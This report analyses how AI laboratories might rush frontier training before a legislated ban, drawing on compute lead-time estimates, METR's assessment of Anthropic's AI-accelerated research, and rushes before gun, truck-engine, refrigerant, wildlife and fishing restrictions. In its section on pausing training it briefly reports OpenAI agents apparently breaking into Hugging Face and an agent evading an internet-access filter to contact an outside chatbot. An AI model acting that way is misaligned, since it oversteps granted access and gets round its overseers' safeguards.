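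Increasing the world's supply of computing power takes longer. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to bring delivered hardware into use, and by late that year it needed only weeks. Chips already on their way could therefore help even in a short notice period, but new buildings could not, because the largest sites take just under two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Each site also needs a power supply, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* notes that a one-gigawatt site draws as much electricity as around a million American homes. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time between deciding to build and switching on.

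Suppose Congress announced a ban on 1 December 2026. With six months' notice, laboratories could use only the sites already running or nearly finished. With 18 months' notice, the ban would start in June 2028. By then, according to Epoch's June projections, Google DeepMind's Goodnight site would have had 2 million H100-equivalents for about eight months, and Meta's Hyperion site would have had 3.7 million for about five. The builders planned both sites without a ban in mind, but the longer notice period would let the laboratories train models there before the ban began.

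### When to start the last run

With a long notice period, a laboratory would not simply start one enormous run on the first day. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) argued that a very long run produces worse results than one that starts later with better chips and methods. It estimated the maximum useful length of a run at 14 to 15 months, which Epoch AI has since lowered to about nine.

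The same reasoning applies to a fixed cutoff date. Say a laboratory starts its last run T years before the cutoff and keeps the methods and chips it had at the start. A longer run performs more operations, but each operation achieves less, because the laboratory chose its methods earlier. Epoch's central estimates are that methods become three times as efficient each year and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much computing for the money. Together that is about a fourfold improvement a year, so the value of the run is proportional to

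T ÷ 4.05^T

This is largest when T = 1 ÷ ln 4.05, or about 0.71 years (8.6 months). A laboratory with 18 months' notice would do best to spend the first nine or so on experiments and shorter runs, then put everything into a final run. With six months' notice, it would start the final run at once. With one month, it would mostly extend runs already under way or give existing models more post-training.

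The estimate is rough, since Epoch's range for the ideal length is 6 to 14 months and engineers can add new chips to a run after it has started. The ideal run is also shorter when methods improve faster. It would last less than five months if they became nine times as efficient each year instead of three times. In that case, capping computation only in the last months before the cutoff (one of the drafting options discussed later) could cover most of the final run.

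### What the extra training would buy

In an early estimate from 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that each tenfold increase in computation lowered a language model's error in predicting text by about 11% of its previous level. On that estimate, a fivefold increase lowers the error by about 8%. Later studies changed the numbers but also found that each further improvement takes more computation than the last. A small fall in this error can still bring a noticeable gain in ability, which is why laboratories keep paying for more computation.

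Another way to judge a fivefold increase is to ask how long it would take laboratories to make the same progress without a rush. On Epoch's figures, training computation grows fivefold a year and methods become three times as efficient, so a new frontier model gets the equivalent of 15 times as much computation as one from a year earlier. At that rate a fivefold increase is worth about seven months of ordinary progress. (This assumes that better methods and more chips are interchangeable, which is only roughly true.)

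A developer would need about six months' notice or more to gain the full seven months. With one month's notice, OpenAI could have used its late-2025 fleet to perform about 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP by moving half its research chips to training, slightly less than Grok 4 took. OpenAI would have had one more large model, but probably not a larger one than it could have trained anyway.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

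Those seven months are based on progress continuing at its earlier pace, but progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up. METR published the most detailed outside assessment so far on 5 November 2026. Its researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, and held about 15 interviews with staff. They estimated that progress in October 2026 was twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to extracts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

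The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, with a great deal of uncertainty, attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI in research. Most of the help came from AI assisting human researchers, and little from AI working alone.

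Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind the estimate, because Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, which may make progress look faster than it is, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. But the pace could also rise further as AI takes over more of the research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

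If METR is right, each month of notice now allows about as much progress as two months did before. A legislator who would once have accepted six months' notice would have to cut it to three to allow the same progress, or to between two and four and a half months given METR's range. Even if no laboratory rushed, six months of ordinary work would bring as much progress as a year did before, and a fivefold increase in training would add about seven months more. So the delay itself may matter more than the rush, at least at a company that has sped up as much as Anthropic, the only one METR studied.

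A legislator who relied on public information would probably underestimate how much more could be trained before a ban took effect. METR compared the risk report that Anthropic published in August with the company's internal data and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anyone counting public releases would also have missed models that Anthropic had trained but not released. Three of these training runs finished between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

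METR saw no sign that a shortage of chips, data or new ideas would hold Anthropic back in the following 12 months, although it had little confidence in that finding. A rush could create such a shortage. If a laboratory moved half its research chips to final training runs, its researchers would have fewer for the experiments that improve its methods. This would hardly matter over a month, but over 18 months it could cancel much of the gain from the rush.

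### Stopping, restarting and cutting corners

Laboratories can stop training quickly and resume it within weeks. In July 2026 OpenAI found that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August it announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Neither company stopped all training, and two of Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training between August and October.

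Stopping a training run is easy because training software regularly saves a copy of the weights. Engineers can later resume from the last copy, so the laboratory loses little apart from time and the cost of idle chips. This helps a government that wants training to end on a particular day, since no laboratory can plausibly claim to need months to wind down a run. But a laboratory could also resume within days if a court suspended the ban.

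The companies could accept the pauses partly because they could make up the lost time later, which a permanent ban would prevent. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent still in training got around a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said within days that it would pause other tool-use training of its most capable models. With a cutoff date a month away, a two-week pause would take up almost half of the remaining time, and managers would be tempted to fix the filter and continue training.

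A hurried laboratory might also skip the small trial runs that reveal faults in a design before it commits hundreds of thousands of chips. If the large run then failed, there might be no time for another. Renting chips at short notice from several companies could also weaken security by giving more people a chance to steal the model's weights.

Safety tests before release are less likely to be cut short, provided that the law exempts any model that exists by the cutoff, because the laboratory could then finish training first and test afterwards. If the model had to be on sale by the cutoff, the laboratory would have to fit both training and testing in before that date. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks, which is too long for a one-month notice period.

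## What happened before gun bans?

Laboratories could fit a good deal of extra training into six months, but they might not try. Gun bans offer some evidence of how people respond to such a deadline. These bans usually exempt guns people already own, and American records show roughly how many guns people bought before each ban took effect.

### The assault weapons ban of 1994

On 13 September 1994 the United States banned the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic guns, which fire once for each pull of the trigger and reload themselves. The law named some models, such as the Colt AR-15 rifle, and covered others by their military-style features. Guns made before that day stayed legal to own and sell. The ban took effect as soon as President Clinton signed it, so there was no delay after enactment to exploit. But the Senate had first voted for it ten months earlier, and the gun trade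 took advantage of that time.

*Impacts of the 1994 Assault Weapons Ban* (Roth and Koper, 1999) found that the price of AR-15s and close copies at least doubled in the year before the ban. Dealers and collectors expected the exempt guns to become valuable, and manufacturers raised output to meet the demand. Production of five groups of assault weapons and their legal substitutes rose from an average of 91,000 a year in 1989–1993 to about 204,000 in 1994. Over the same period, production of the cheap Lorcin and Davis pistols, which the law did not ban, fell by about 35%, so a general boom in gun sales does not explain the increase. The 1994 total covers the whole year, however, so it includes some legal substitutes made after the ban.

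The collectors had misjudged the market. Within months of the ban, AR-15 prices fell back to near their 1992 level and stayed there until at least mid-1996. Roth and Koper attribute the fall to the glut of exempt guns and to new legal substitutes. Manufacturers could make a banned rifle legal by, for example, replacing its pistol grip with a stock with a thumb hole.

So the expectation of a scarcity rent can cause a rush even if the rent never materializes. The rush helps to destroy the rent, as in the earlier game between two laboratories. Substitutes could also destroy the rent on an exempt AI model. If a law banned training above 10^25 FLOP, and developers learned to make nearly equal models with slightly less compute, owning an exempt model would be worth little.

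### Machine guns after 1986

Machine guns, which keep firing while the shooter holds the trigger, became permanently scarce after the federal government closed its register to new civilian guns on 19 May 1986. Federal law had required owners to register machine guns since 1934. Owners could still sell the ones already on the register.

An M16, the military version of the AR-15, cost a civilian around $1,000 in the mid-1980s. Registered M16s now sell for tens of thousands of dollars, while a new semi-automatic AR-15, which is mechanically very similar, can cost less than $1,000. Inflation and collectors' tastes explain some of the rise, but most of the price gap between the two rifles comes from scarcity. Nobody could legally make a substitute that fired automatically in the same way, and Congress has left both the ban and the exemption in place for 40 years.

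A training ban might create either kind of market. Exempt models would resemble machine guns if the ban were permanent and covered every way of making a comparable model. They would resemble the rifles of 1994 if smaller models, better post-training or foreign laboratories could supply something almost as good. AI models can also become outdated, whereas a 40-year-old machine gun works as well as it did when new.

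### A surge without a ban

People may also rush to buy guns when they expect a ban that never comes. On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. President Obama called for a new assault weapons ban, which the Senate rejected in April 2013. *Firearms and accidental deaths* (Levine and McKnight, 2017) estimated that Americans bought about 3 million extra guns in those months.

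They based the estimate on background checks, which licensed dealers request before a sale to find out whether the buyer may legally own a gun. They also used Google searches about buying and cleaning guns as a sign that more people were handling them. They compared accidental gun deaths from December 2012 to April 2013 with deaths in other months between 2008 and 2015, and tested whether deaths rose more in states where sales had risen more. They found 57 additional deaths, 18 of them among children, according to The Washington Times (2017). Accidental gun deaths were 27% higher than expected overall and 64% higher among children. *The Science of Selling Gun Control* (2017), published by the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm (NRA-ILA), criticized their choice of periods.

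The extra gun sales are more relevant to a training ban than the deaths are, but it is uncertain why people bought the guns. The Washington Post's *Surge In Gun Sales After Sandy Hook* (2017) attributed the surge to fear of new laws. According to Cosmos' *Mass shootings trigger waves of accidental deaths, study finds*, David Studdert and colleagues studied California handgun sales after mass shootings and thought buyers feared for their safety. After the 2015 attack in San Bernardino, handgun sales rose by 85% in that city but by only 35% in the rest of the state. Any new state law would have applied equally in both places, so fear of crime must explain part of the increase.

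Both motives were probably at work after Sandy Hook, so not all 3 million guns should be attributed to the expected ban. The two motives can't be separated using background check counts. Congress never passed a ban, so no fall in sales under a new law offset the guns people bought in anticipation of one. The failed climate bill of 2010 may have had the same result on a much smaller scale.

### Bans with little or no warning

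Massachusetts has the best data on a surprise ban. The state had banned assault weapons in 1998, including "copies or duplicates" of named models, but nobody had defined the phrase, and shops sold many rifles very similar to the AR-15. On the morning of 20 July 2016, the state's attorney general announced that most of these were illegal copies. She had mailed letters to gun dealers two days earlier. Her interpretation applied immediately, but she promised not to take action against anyone over guns sold before that day.

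Balakrishna and Wilbur (2021), in *Do Firearm Markets Comply with Firearm Restrictions?*, measured the response using the state's register of gun sales. They used a statistical model to predict daily sales from past sales, the calendar and the number of new gun licences, then compared the predictions with actual sales. Over five days, people bought 1,349 more assault rifles than predicted, an increase of 560%. Most of the extra sales were on the day of the announcement. Sales of rifles that clearly fell outside the ban rose by only 87%, or 37 guns.

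In the three weeks after that, assault rifle sales were 211 below the prediction, a drop of 58%. If sales had stayed that low, the drop would have cancelled out the surge after about 19 weeks. Balakrishna and Wilbur give 6.4 weeks, but they seem to have treated the three-week shortfall as a weekly one. Some of the surge may also not be real, because dealers entered the dates themselves and could have backdated later sales to 20 July.

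Even an immediate ban left time for a small rush to buy guns, because shops were open when people heard the news. A laboratory, by contrast, could not finish a new frontier model in a day.

Dealers also kept selling the banned rifles after the ban. In 2017 they registered about a third as many sales of these rifles as in comparable earlier periods. The attorney general had asked for voluntary compliance, and Balakrishna and Wilbur found no evidence of stricter enforcement. Illegal sales after a deadline can eventually outnumber the rushed sales before it.

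New Zealand acted almost as fast. On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. The next day, the prime minister promised to change the gun laws. On 21 March, the government issued an order that moved most semi-automatic guns into a licence class that few owners held, so buyers had a few days' warning. New Zealand did not register most rifles at the time, so it is hard to measure sales in those days as precisely as in Massachusetts.

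In April, New Zealand's parliament also banned possession of the guns, so people who had rushed to buy them could not keep them. The government bought back more than 50,000 guns and paid up to 95% of the list price for those in nearly new condition, so hurried buyers lost little money. Similarly, if a legislature took away a laboratory's exemption but refunded the cost of training, it would remove much of the deterrent to rushing.

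### Bans with months of notice

In May 2022 Canada's government announced a freeze on handgun sales, which took effect almost five months later, in October. Shops reported heavy demand in the meantime, and in August the government blocked most handgun imports. Dealers could still sell the stock they had but could no longer easily replace it. Canada registers handguns, so its records of transfers during those months could show how much the import ban reduced the rush. A government could similarly restrict deliveries of new AI chips before a training ban, although laboratories would already have a large stock.

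In Virginia, legislators introduced an assault weapons ban in January 2026, Governor Abigail Spanberger signed it in May, and it was due to take effect on 1 July. People could keep the guns they already owned. According to Mondaq's *New Laws In Virginia 2026 And Legislative Highlights* (2026), the legislature had passed essentially the same bill in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. Comparing 2025 with 2026 therefore also means comparing buyers who could expect the ban to fail with buyers who could expect it to pass.

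| Month | Background checks in 2025 | Background checks in 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 47,069 | 79,846 | 70% |
| April | 40,343 | 72,011 | 78% |
| May | 37,167 | 75,376 | 103% |
| June | 36,217 | 123,699 | 242% |

The first three rows are FBI figures from Fox News' *Virginia gun sales spike ahead of July 1 assault weapons ban* (2026). The last row, from American Rifleman's *June Gun Purchases up Nearly 12 Percent* (2026), is the gun industry trade association's estimate, which leaves out checks for gun permits. All four rows count checks for every kind of gun, including guns the ban did not cover.

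Another new law makes the April and May figures harder to interpret. From 22 April, Virginia also required background checks on private sales, which would have raised the count even if people had bought no more guns. A judge halted those checks in early June (Mirshahi, 2026, *Background checks on Virginia gun sales halted once again*), so they should have added little to the June figure. This makes the jump in June stronger evidence that people were buying more guns.

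Sales of silencers, short-barrelled rifles and the few other items that need special federal approval also dropped sharply after the deadline. Virginia had 18,235 background checks for these items in June, according to The Shooting Wire's *NSSF-Adjusted NICS Background Checks for June 2026* (2026), and 7,599 in July, according to NRA Women's *July 2026 NSSF-Adjusted NICS Checks Show 8.5 Percent YOY Increase* (2026). Checks fell by 58% in Virginia, compared with 18% in the rest of the country, apparently because Virginians had brought purchases forward.

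In the last days of June, two judges blocked the police and several prosecutors from enforcing Virginia's ban on assault weapons sales, according to WTVR's *Virginia assault weapons sales ban blocked by judges*. Most of the buying was over by then. Despite the rulings, one Richmond shop stopped selling the affected guns because it did not want to take the risk.

The manager of that shop also said that first-time buyers had flooded in over the previous three to four weeks. In Massachusetts, by contrast, buyers new to the state's records accounted for only 2.5% of the surge in assault rifle purchases. One manager's impression is weak evidence, but there is good reason to expect a difference, because a Massachusetts gun licence took five or six weeks to arrive, so only people who already had one could respond to a surprise. A long notice period might similarly let a company that had never trained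 a frontier model rent chips, hire engineers and train its first.

### When buyers acted

Colorado gave even longer notice, passing a law in 2025 that took effect on 1 August 2026. Buyers of semi-automatic guns with detachable magazines now need a card from the local sheriff and must complete a safety course, though the law does not ban the guns. It exempts earlier purchases. The state processed 59,452 background checks in July 2026, up from 20,172 in July 2025, according to Denver7's *Colorado sees record spike in firearm background checks* (2026). One shop's manager said its customers were buying almost nothing but the affected guns.

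Although buyers had more than a year, many waited until the last few weeks. Colorado Politics' *Colorado residents rush to buy guns ahead of new restrictions* (2026) reports that business had tripled at one Denver shop, where an employee said the last three weeks had been "nonstop". Colorado requires buyers to wait three days to collect a gun, so the practical deadline was 28 July. At midday that day, 6,504 applications were still waiting for a check.

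Laboratories would probably also act late, but they would be waiting deliberately, whereas some Coloradans had only just noticed the law.

Officials can affect how many people beat a deadline. Colorado roughly doubled its background-check staff to handle the surge. The head of the ATF, the federal agency that approves silencers and similar items, said it had processed every pending application from Virginia before 1 July, according to Townhall's *ATF Director Robert Cekada Stands Up for Virginia's Gun Owners* (2026). American laboratories need no permit for a training run, so they would not face a queue for approval unless Congress created one.

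One can compare the sizes of these rushes by calculating how long it would normally take to sell or make the extra guns.

| Rule | Warning | Measure | Extra guns or checks, in normal time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, 2016 | Almost none | Assault rifle sales over five days | 4 weeks |
| Colorado, 2026 | More than a year | All background checks in July | 2 months |
| Virginia, 2026 | Just under six months | All background checks from March to June | More than 4 months |
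| Federal ban, 1994 | Ten months from the first Senate vote | Production of assault weapons and substitutes in 1994 | 15 months |

The surprise ban produced the smallest rush, but the cases differ too much to yield a formula. For example, the Colorado figure leaves out every month before July, and a permit requirement gives people less reason to hurry than a ban does. Virginia's figure would be larger if it counted only the guns the law banned.

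### From gun buyers to laboratories

These cases leave little doubt that people will rush to acquire something that a law is about to ban if the law will let them keep it. They are much weaker evidence of what happens without that exemption, because every American law here exempted existing guns. New Zealand later banned possession, but buyers there had only a few days to act and could not be sure that such a ban was coming. The belief that a possession ban or a cutoff date set in the past would prevent a rush to train models therefore rests mainly on the economic reasoning.

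Gun buyers also differ from laboratories in ways that affect the size of a rush. Hundreds of thousands of people can each spend several hundred dollars on a gun, usually for their own use. In Massachusetts, people who bought five or more rifles accounted for only 8.3% of the rifles sold during the surge. No single buyer had to worry, as a frontier laboratory would, that their purchase would make the law stricter.

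The gun manufacturers of 1994 are a closer match for AI laboratories. They already had factories and a commercial reason to produce more before a deadline, and they more than doubled their output. But they could sell each gun while prices were high and leave collectors with the loss when prices later fell. A laboratory that trained an extra model would normally keep it, so it would bear the loss if the scarcity rent never appeared.

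## What happened before emission limits, product bans and conservation bans?

Freight companies are a closer comparison to AI laboratories than gun buyers are, because they buy expensive equipment to earn money and can work out what a deadline will cost them. In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finalized exhaust limits for heavy diesel engines from model year 2007 onwards, which cut the permitted soot and nitrogen oxides by 90% or more each. Buyers had about six years to decide whether to get one more truck with the old engine, which they could keep driving after the limits took effect.

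Buying a truck before the limits took effect saved a modest amount. EPA expected the new equipment to add $3,230 to a truck's price and $4,600 to its lifetime running costs. Industry forecasters expected surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000, on vehicles that could cost well over $100,000. Many buyers also distrusted an engine technology they had never used.

Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, looked for early buying in monthly US sales of the heaviest class of truck from 1991 to 2015. Canada adopted the same emission limits at the same time and car sales follow different trends, so neither was a good comparison group, and they used a statistical model that accounted for economic output, the price of oil, the year and the season. Sales were about 4,450 trucks a month higher than expected in the seven months before the limits took effect, and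 about 5,230 a month lower in the seven months after. The published version (2018) put the total increase before the limits at 31,164 trucks, a little over two months of normal sales, and described the slump that followed as symmetric.

The timing of that estimate is doubtful. The working paper dates the standard to July 2007, but the truck trade treated the start of 2007 as the deadline. Truckinginfo's *2007 Truck Market* (March 2007) reported that many buyers had moved purchases from 2007 into 2006. If the trade's date is right, six of the seven "before" months came after the deadline. The model also gives each year its own average level of sales, so it could largely miss a boom that lasted throughout 2006.

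The split between surge and slump also depends on the length of the periods used. When the researchers used five-month periods, the surge shrank to about 2,250 trucks a month and the slump grew to 9,500. With six-month periods, the surge was 7,400 and the slump 4,000. Sales dropped by 9,000 to 12,000 trucks a month in every version, but it is unclear how much of that drop came from earlier buying.

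Industry estimates of the rush are larger. Truckinginfo put it at around 55,000 trucks. NADA, the car and truck dealers' association, cites a survey by the consultancy NERA that counted 104,077 extra trucks in 2005 and 2006, followed by a shortfall of 149,272 in 2007 and 2008. Dealers have an interest in making such rules look disruptive. A recession also began in December 2007, so the new engines can't account for the whole shortfall. Together, the estimates range from about two to seven months of normal sales.

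Large trucking companies did most of the early buying, according to an analyst quoted by Truckinginfo, partly because smaller ones may have lacked the money. Factory capacity limited early buying for companies of all sizes. Work Truck's *New Emissions Rules Promise Disruption in Truck Sales* (2006) reported a record 43,100 orders in a single month, but said manufacturers were already working close to capacity.

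### Truck standards without a clear rush

Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found no similarly strong effect around the standards of 1998, 2002 and 2010. They suggest the effect was stronger in 2007 because that year's engines cost more and were less familiar. But the 2002 case is disputed. Engine makers had agreed in a 1998 legal settlement to meet the 2004 limits by October 2002. Lam and Bausell (2007) found that truck production in the United States and Canada rose by 20–23% in the six months before that deadline. They thought early buying and other uncertainties might explain the increase.

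ERM (2022), a consultancy, found no evidence that early buying and later slumps had affected employment in truck manufacturing around four rules, including the 2007 rule. NRDC's *Setting the Record Straight on Clean Truck Standards* explains that ERM compared heavy trucks with cars and light trucks, which faced no new exhaust limits at the time. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins had rejected that comparison because the economy and oil prices affect the two markets differently. Employment is also a poor measure of a short rush, since a factory can run overtime instead of hiring.

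The Union of Concerned Scientists' *New Analysis Shows Truck Manufacturers' Scare Tactic* cites four studies of the 2007 rule that disagree about the size and timing of any rush, and uses the disagreement to dismiss the industry's warnings. That dismissal goes too far, given the record orders and reports from the time of why companies placed them, but it is fair to say that nobody has measured the rush well.

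Even a large rush did limited damage in this case. The 2018 paper estimates the environmental cost at up to $118 million over the lives of the extra trucks, while EPA had projected that the standard would prevent 8,300 deaths a year. A rush of this kind slightly reduces the benefits of a good rule, which is hardly a reason to abandon it.

The 2027 truck standard should provide another test, though probably not a clear one. EPA adopted it in December 2022, cutting the limit on nitrogen oxides by about a further 80% and giving buyers about four years' notice. In March 2025 the agency said it would reconsider the rule, so buyers no longer knew how much they would save by buying early. A 25% tariff on imported heavy trucks then took effect in November 2025, which gave some buyers a separate reason to hurry. Freight rates had also been weak for several years. A change in orders in 2025 or 2026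 therefore can't show by itself whether the standard caused a new wave of early buying.

### Refrigerant gases in the European Union

The European Union restricted a product more directly when it capped the amount of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) that companies could put on its market from January 2015. HFCs, the main group of fluorinated gases, are used in refrigerators and air conditioners and warm the climate strongly when they leak. The EU published the regulation in May 2014, so importers had just over seven months' notice of the final text and more than two years' notice of the proposal.

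The European Environment Agency, which collects the companies' reports, recorded a large jump in imports in 2014 and a fall in 2015, and linked the jump to stockpiling before the quotas. The evidence comes from comparing neighbouring years, without a control group. Still, the pattern fits well with companies simply importing earlier, because they could use stockpiled gas in place of gas they would otherwise have imported later.

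The first quotas depended on what each company had sold from 2009 to 2012, so nobody could earn a larger one by importing more in 2014. But importers still had a reason to rush, because they could sell gas already on the market without using up quota. Similarly, an AI law that based training licences on a laboratory's past activity might still cause a rush if it let the laboratory keep using whatever it trained before the deadline.

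### Wildlife trade

Traders get a similar warning under CITES, the treaty on international trade in endangered species. It allows trade in many species if the exporting country issues a permit, but bans commercial trade in the most threatened ones. A government that wants to move a species into the banned group must normally submit its proposal at least 150 days before a conference of the treaty's members. If they agree, the ban takes effect 90 days after the meeting. Traders therefore have at least eight months to export the species legally before the ban.

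In *Can bans stimulate wildlife trade?*, Rivalan, Delmas and colleagues (2007) argued that last-minute bans can increase trade. According to an announcement of the study reposted on the blog The Student Zone (2007), moving a species into the banned group "is associated with a spike in trade volumes". The researchers worried that trade would then continue illegally. They favoured managing species earlier and more flexibly, so that fewer would need a ban at short notice.

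A proposed ban may not have caused the trade growth associated with it, because governments tend to propose bans when trade is already growing. That growth might have continued for a while even if nobody had heard about the proposal, and a comparison of trade before and after the announcement would count it as part of the rush.

A later study covered nearly four decades and every mammal and reptile species whose extinction risk the International Union for Conservation of Nature had assessed. Its lead author, the economist Hugo Mialon, reported large spikes in legal trade before bans on reptile species but none before bans on mammals, according to Emory University (2022). He thought this might explain why the bans had affected the two groups differently. The contrast suggests that eight months' notice does not automatically cause a spike.

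Permits did not prevent the spikes in reptile trade. Exporting countries could have refused to issue them, but a government that earns money from the trade or opposed the ban has little reason to refuse. A licensing office limits a rush only if it is told to, and that instruction would come from rules against stockpiling.

### Fishing before a closure

The best-known estimate of a rush before a conservation ban comes from the Phoenix Islands Protected Area, a stretch of the central Pacific about the size of California. The island nation of Kiribati closed it to all commercial fishing on 1 January 2015. *The blue paradox* (McDermott, Meng and colleagues, 2019) found that the closure first appeared in Google search activity on 1 September 2013, which gave fishing companies 16 months' notice.

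The researchers used satellite data that track boats and classify their movements as fishing or not fishing. They compared the protected area with the waters around Kiribati's other two island groups, 500 to 1,000 kilometres away, where boats caught mostly the same kinds of tuna. Fishing in the two regions followed nearly the same trend until August 2013. After that it rose by 130% in the protected area but did not rise in the comparison waters. Fishing in the protected area fell to almost nothing once the closure began. The closure took a year and a half to prevent as much fishing as the rush had added.

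McDermott and colleagues found a rush in shared waters, where the groundwater study mentioned earlier would predict little or none. They offer some possible explanations. Kiribati sold fishing rights to some of the boats, so the waters were not completely open to all. Companies that knew the area well may also have had informal control over it. Each fleet's extra fishing was roughly proportional to its earlier fishing there, and South Korean boats were the most active both before and during the rush.

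Hanich, Rotjan and colleagues (2018), in *Unraveling the blue paradox*, reject the whole interpretation. They attribute the surge to a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that moves tuna eastwards, and say that fishing also surged across several countries' waters and the high seas. The comparison waters don't fully answer this objection because one of the two island groups lies west of the protected area and the other east, so fishing could have fallen in one and risen in the other while their total stayed flat.

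The timing somewhat supports McDermott and colleagues, because the El Niño became strong only in 2015, after the closure, whereas fishing in the two regions had begun to diverge by late 2013. Allowing for sea temperature also did not change the estimate much. In their reply, McDermott and colleagues defended the finding but agreed that more research was needed on why boats behaved this way. The closure probably caused some extra fishing, but the 130% estimate is too uncertain to use as a forecast for other cases.

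A second closure shows how easily good fishing can be mistaken for a rush. On 15 September 2016, President Obama created a protected area in the Atlantic, southeast of Massachusetts, where most commercial fishing had to stop on 14 November. Lynham (2022), in *Fishing activity before closure, during closure, and after reopening*, found that several tuna boats entered the area in those two months, although none had fished there at that time of year in 2014 or 2015. But activity rose just as much in nearby waters that were staying open, because fishing was good across the region that autumn.

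The boats also had little to lose, because more than 99% of the three affected fisheries' activity had taken place elsewhere and the main squid and mackerel seasons fell outside the two-month window. Lynham's result is therefore good evidence that notice alone doesn't cause a rush, but it gives little indication of what would have happened if the area had been valuable.

### Trees cut to keep woodpeckers away

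Under the US Endangered Species Act, a landowner may not kill an endangered animal or damage its habitat. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, so a forest owner in North Carolina who let trees grow old could attract the bird and lose the right to cut them. The restriction might arrive in any year rather than on a fixed date, and an owner can avoid it by cutting early.

Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, tested whether landowners cut trees early to avoid the Act's restrictions. They compared forest plots at different distances from known woodpecker colonies. In data from the 1980s, owners closer to the colonies were more likely to cut, and cut their trees at a younger age. When Lueck (2004) also looked at the 1990s, he found little evidence of early cutting. In the national forests of the Pacific Northwest, home to the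 northern spotted owl, the same law reduced logging, because the government owned the trees and did not need to avoid its own rules.

"Safe harbor" agreements, introduced in the 1990s, may explain part of the change. According to News From The States, an owner who signs one promises to maintain the number of woodpeckers already on the land. If more arrive, the owner may remove the new birds' trees after giving officials 60 days' notice to try to move the birds. Letting a forest grow old then carries much less risk, so the owner has less reason to cut it early.

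An earlier paper, *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (Michael 1998), found that timber companies responded to the threat of restrictions but other private owners did not. The companies presumably kept closer track of the law and already had plans and crews for cutting.

Notice of a more specific restriction can provoke a wider response. *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (List, Margolis and Osgood, 2006) studied land near Tucson, Arizona, that the government proposed to protect for a small owl. It estimated that owners developed this land about a year earlier than they otherwise would have. The land's price also fell when the government published its map of the proposed area, which suggests that buyers took the threat seriously. When officials told residents of Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, that they were mapping woodpecker habitat there,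 landowners began cutting down mature pines, according to Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006).

Opponents of the law have emphasized these findings. *Anti-Conservation Incentives* (2007), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites four studies as powerful evidence that the law harms the species it is meant to protect. The studies do show harm on some private land, but judging the law as a whole would require weighing that loss against the habitat the law saved, including the federal forests where logging fell.

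### The cases compared

The next table includes the gun laws, with surges again expressed in normal time where possible.

| Rule | Notice | Who could act | Surge | Compared with | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US truck engines, 2007 | 6 years | Freight companies | 2 to 7 months of sales | Expected sales; industry estimates | Slump at least as large in most estimates |
| US truck engines, 2002 | About 4 years | Freight companies | Production up 20–23% for six months, or no strong effect | Expected output or sales | Uncertain |
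| EU quotas on HFCs, 2015 | 7 months from the final text | Importers | Large | Neighbouring years | Imports fell |
| CITES bans | At least 8 months | Traders with permits | Large for reptiles, none for mammals | Trade at other times | Legal trade banned |
| Phoenix Islands, 2015 | 16 months | Fleets already fishing there | 130%, disputed | Other Kiribati waters | Fishing banned |
| Atlantic protected area, 2016 | 2 months | Mainly tuna boats | None | Nearby waters | No measurable change in catches |
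| Woodpecker habitat | No fixed date | Forest owners | Earlier cutting in the 1980s, little in the 1990s | Plots farther from the birds | Trees take decades to regrow |
| Owl habitat, Arizona | From the first proposal | Landowners | Development about a year early | Other land | Buildings remain |
| Massachusetts rifles, 2016 | Almost none | Licensed gun owners | 4 weeks of sales | Predicted sales | Sales 58% below prediction for three weeks |
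| Virginia guns, 2026 | Just under 6 months | Eligible buyers | More than 4 months of checks | Same months of 2025 | Checks for silencers and similar items fell by 58% |
| Colorado guns, 2026 | More than a year | Eligible buyers | 2 months of checks | July 2025 | Not yet clear |
| US assault weapons, 1994 | 10 months | Manufacturers | 15 months of output | Average of 1989–1993 | Prices collapsed |

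Longer notice does not reliably produce a larger surge. Truck sales may have risen by only a couple of months' worth after six years' notice of the truck standard, while gun production rose by more than a year's worth after ten months' warning of the 1994 ban. The size of the surge seems to have depended more on what people stood to gain and whether they could act in time. Rushes are also probably less common than the table suggests, because researchers are more likely to study a deadline after someone has noticed a surge.

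### Which comparisons fit AI?

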